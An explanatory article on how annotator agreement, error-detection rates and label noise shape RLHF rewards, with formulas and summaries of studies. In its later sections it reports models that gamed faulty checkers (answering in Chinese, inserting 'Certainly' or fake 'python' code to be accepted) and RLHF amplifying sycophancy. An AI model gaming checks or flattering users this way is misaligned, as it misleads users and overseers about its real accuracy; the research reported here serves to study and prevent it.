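Agreement sets an upper limit on annotators' accuracy but doesn't show how far below it they fall. If two people agree on 92% of yes-or-no labels, their average accuracy is at most 96%, because one of them is wrong every time they disagree. How useful their labels are for training depends more on the errors they both miss, and on whether those errors share a pattern that a model can learn.

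### From agreement to accuracy

In the simplest model, two annotators each label a sentence correctly with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

In the Fine-Grained RLHF data, 92% agreement on factual errors therefore implies about 96% accuracy, and 83% agreement on irrelevance implies about 91%. Both estimates are close to the highest accuracy possible at those levels of agreement.

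Some of the model's assumptions do little harm. One is that annotators do better than chance, which has to be assumed because two people who were right only 4% of the time would also agree on 92% of labels. Another is that they are equally accurate. If one were perfect and the other right 92% of the time, they would still agree on 92% of labels, and their average accuracy would still be 96%. The difference in accuracy matters only if the weaker annotator labels the rest of the data alone.

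Independence matters much more. Whatever causes the mistakes,

disagreement = 2 × (average error rate − share of labels both get wrong)

Suppose two annotators rely on the same mistaken web page and both misjudge the same 10% of sentences. If they disagree on another 8%, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy is only 86% even though they agree on 92% of sentences. AI judges also share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes.

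The model also requires every sentence to have a correct label. That is reasonable when people are marking wrong dates, but "91% accurate" may mean little when they are marking irrelevance.

Finally, the model assumes that annotators are equally likely to misjudge true and false sentences, which is badly wrong when people overlook errors. The first-pass medical annotators studied by Cecil and Freedman agreed about 85% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of 92% under the model. But they found only 21% of the errors and left about 98% of the correct sections unmarked. If 40% of sections contained an error, their accuracy was 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.98, or 67%.

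### From accuracy to reward

Suppose a sentence earns +1 if an annotator leaves it unmarked and −1 if the annotator marks an error. With sensitivity s and specificity c, a true sentence earns 2c − 1 on average and a false one earns 1 − 2s. The difference is what teaches the model to prefer true sentences:

reward gap = 2(s + c − 1)

With the medical annotators' figures, a true sentence receives +0.96 and a false one +0.58, a gap of 0.38, compared with 2 for perfect annotators. The table shows how the gap depends on sensitivity, with specificity fixed at 98% and errors in 40% of sentences.

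| Errors each annotator finds | Raw agreement | Accuracy implied by agreement | Actual accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 84% | 91% | 67% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 78% | 87% | 79% | 0.96 |
| 79% | 84% | 91% | 90% | 1.54 |
| 95% | 94% | 97% | 97% | 1.86 |

At the same 84% agreement, the gap can therefore be 0.38 or 1.54.

Statisticians call s + c − 1 Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who marks true and false sentences equally often. If annotators err independently, J can be calculated from kappa, the share of sentences they mark (m) and the share that are really false (p):

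J² = kappa × m(1 − m) ÷ (p(1 − p))

When annotators mark about as many sentences as are false, J is the square root of kappa. The estimated kappas for Fine-Grained RLHF, 0.82 for facts and 0.66 for irrelevance, would give gaps of about 1.8 and 1.6. These estimates are too high if both workers missed the same errors.

The size of each reward can matter as well as the gap between rewards. A model that loses a point for a false sentence does better to leave it out, but if a false sentence receives +0.58, padding an answer with doubtful claims raises the total reward. Annotators have to catch more than half of the errors before a false sentence loses points on average.

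### What a reward model makes of the labels

A reward model trained on such labels can lose the small gap that remains. The one Wu and colleagues used for facts gives −1 only to sentences it classifies as containing an error. If annotators marked a plainly false sentence 21% of the time, a reward model that predicted their marks accurately would never put the chance of a mark above 21%. With the usual cut-off of 50%, it would give every sentence +1, so the gap would be zero.

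Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to avoid this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), provided the developer knows both error rates. If q is the probability that a sentence is false, the probability that an annotator marks it is

(1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × q = 0.02 + 0.19q

A sentence that is as likely to be false as true has a q of 0.5, so the right cut-off is 0.115. Counting each "error" label about 7.7 times as heavily as each "no error" label during training has the same effect.

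Their other method adjusts the penalty for each wrong prediction so that the noise cancels out on average. The same algebra works for rewards. If an unmarked sentence received +1.21 and a marked one −9.32, true sentences would again average +1 and false ones −1. But a true sentence that someone marked by mistake would also receive −9.32, so the developer needs far more labels for such mistakes to average out. The error from limited data can grow in proportion to 1 ÷ J, and offsetting this here could take roughly 28 times as many labels.

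*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that most such corrections need the error rates, which researchers must assume or estimate from clean or repeated labels. The corrections by Natarajan and colleagues also treat all false sentences as equally hard to spot. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the theory to mistakes that depend on the item, which is closer to how people annotate. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which the labels followed the model's own typical mistakes, and a correction failed even with the true error rates.

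### Random mistakes weaken the signal

If annotators' mistakes are random, true sentences still earn more than false ones on average, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for training in which a checker accepts or rejects each answer and the algorithm compares several answers to the same question. If p is the share of wrong answers, then

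rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below. The researchers estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. By the same rule, the medical annotators' 0.19 would require about five times as many.

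Gupta and Joshi tested the theory by training a small model on programming tasks with artificial noise. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The noise also lowered the model's final score, which was 20.8 without noise. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected good programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted bad ones. Missed errors therefore lowered the score more than false alarms did at the same J.

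A longer run can't always make up for noise, because RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far training can go. In an idealised case with one reward, training ends when it has multiplied the odds of a false sentence by

e^(−weight × reward gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues used a β of 0.3 and a weight of 0.5 for facts. If 32% of sentences were false at the start, perfect labels would bring that down to about 2%, but labels with a gap of 0.38 would bring it down only to 20%. A developer who knew the gap was so small could raise the weight to compensate.

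Some models seem to tolerate a lot of noise. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, which gives a J of 0.2, almost the same as the medical annotators'. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on the test, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Qwen's result may also overstate how well models learn from noisy labels, because random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points. That model could reproduce many of the test questions from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before.

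No particular accuracy guarantees that training will succeed. The survey cites a study in which AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet the language model trained with the factual reward model in Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer factual errors, even though that reward model was only 77.8% accurate.

### Experiments with swapped preferences

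Accuracy at picking the preferred answer, the usual test of a reward model, can fail to show how much label noise has weakened the training signal. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) trained reward models on human preferences between chatbot answers after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion took 33%. But accuracy barely changed at first, and the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped.

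The damage was clearer when the reward models had to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the choice improved on a random pick, and at 50% the improvement disappeared. The faulty reward models still gave their chosen answers higher and higher scores as the number of candidates grew. A developer watching only those scores would have thought that everything was working. (A reward model trained on the original labels judged the results, so any mistakes in those labels affected the test too.)

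*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that moderate random noise reduces reward models' accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 0.84 to 0.80 with 25% random labels and to 0.76 with 50%. With a systematic shift in the ratings, accuracy stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. This makes sense if the shift affects all answers alike, because their order then stays mostly the same.

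Wenbin Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Swapping the pairs with the largest score differences left most of the signal intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. People are most likely to disagree about close pairs, so random swaps probably understate the harm from the same number of human mistakes.

The number of mistakes may also be large. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset Wenbin Wu used. If those labels had been swapped at random, J would be 0.22. But many of these pairs may have no right answer, so the noisy labels may not all be mistakes. Even so, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that training a reward model on a more reliable subset of preferences can produce better language models. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few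 carefully checked labels to correct for noise in the rest.

### Mistakes with a pattern

If annotators tend to miss the same kind of error, training can teach the model to make that kind of error. The table illustrates this by converting error rates from Hosking and colleagues' study of confident wording into average rewards, with +1 for an answer judged free of factual errors and −1 for any other.

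| Style of answer | Reward from crowdworkers' labels | Reward from researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +0.86 | +0.75 |
| No special instruction | +0.91 | +0.59 |
| Assertive | +0.96 | +0.51 |

Of these three styles, the assertive one gets the highest reward from the crowdworkers' labels and the lowest from the researchers' labels. Collecting more labels from the same crowdworkers would only reinforce this bias in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and giving annotators sources.

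Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what such patterns do to training. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and deliberately built faults into the program that checked the answers. When the checker made random errors, or rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned more slowly but reached almost the same final result. Even when it rejected every answer in English, both models learned to get answers accepted, one by answering in Chinese and the other by repeating English words until the software no longer recognised the language.

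Accepting wrong answers was much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model trained with a faultless checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because the model could earn full reward without improving. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, as the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

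The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were nearly right. Egashira and colleagues limited these near misses to answers that were too high, or to answers that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers the checker would accept, but the models did worse, probably because all the checker's remaining mistakes pushed them in one direction.

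Whether the model learned to exploit a trigger word or phrase depended mainly on how often it already produced it and whether the answers containing it tended to be right. Rare phrases that usually came with wrong answers disappeared before the model could exploit them. A confident tone is neither rare nor hard to produce, so a model could easily pick it up from annotators. Obscure facts are a less clear case because a model can't choose the question. But it can choose which details to add, and training could push it towards details that annotators rarely check. Experiments on arithmetic with artificial faults can't show how strong either effect would be with human marks.

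The evidence from human labels is more direct for flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to favour answers that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such a bias passes into the reward model and then into the language model's behaviour. If answers that endorse the user's opinion score higher on average, training makes the model produce more of them, even if each annotator's bias is small.

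### Uncertain boundaries

Disagreement over where an error begins and ends mainly affects rewards for single words. Suppose three annotators all notice that "The tower is older than the bridge" is false. One marks "older", another marks "The tower", and the third marks the whole sentence. If each word gets +1 when unmarked and −1 when marked, "older" averages only −0.33, and "bridge" averages +0.33. If the sentence gets a single reward instead, all three annotators give it −1.

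Overlong marks harm the training signal less. If half of the annotators mark "opened in 1899" in a 20-word sentence and the rest mark only "1899", J over the words is still about 0.95. But the extra marks always fall on the words next to the error, so a model could become slightly less likely to write "opened in", although correct sentences containing the same words would mostly offset this.

Rewards for whole sentences also penalize the correct words in a faulty sentence. Under the rule Wu and colleagues used, a mark that ran one word into the next sentence would make that sentence count as faulty too. They didn't train a model with word-level rewards from the same marks, so the benefit of larger units is plausible but untested. Larger units also don't help with missed errors. If nobody notices that the tower opened in 1889, the sentence earns +1 whatever the unit.

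### What to measure besides agreement

An annotation project should estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, because the reward gap depends on both. This requires a sample in which reviewers search all the text again, including passages that nobody marked. About 100 false sentences are enough to estimate sensitivity to within roughly 10 percentage points. To find that many, reviewers would have to check about 310 sentences if 32% are false, or about 2,000 if only 5% are. Measuring sensitivity therefore takes more reviewing as models make fewer errors.

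Reviewers should also compare sensitivity across kinds of text, such as cautious and confident answers or well-known and obscure facts. An average of 60% could mean that annotators catch 60% of errors everywhere, which weakens the signal evenly, or that they catch 90% in cautious answers and 30% in confident ones, which rewards a confident tone. Keeping each annotator's marks, rather than only a majority or soft label, lets researchers check whether one person caused such a difference.

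These figures can change during training because the model starts to write differently. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. They recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, alongside scores from a more trustworthy check. For human marks, that check would be new annotators searching the trained model's answers with more time and better evidence.

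Carefully checked labels can also be used during training. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker at every tenth step, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. Models whose accuracy had collapsed needed the checker at every second step, and they usually kept producing the trigger words even after their answers improved.
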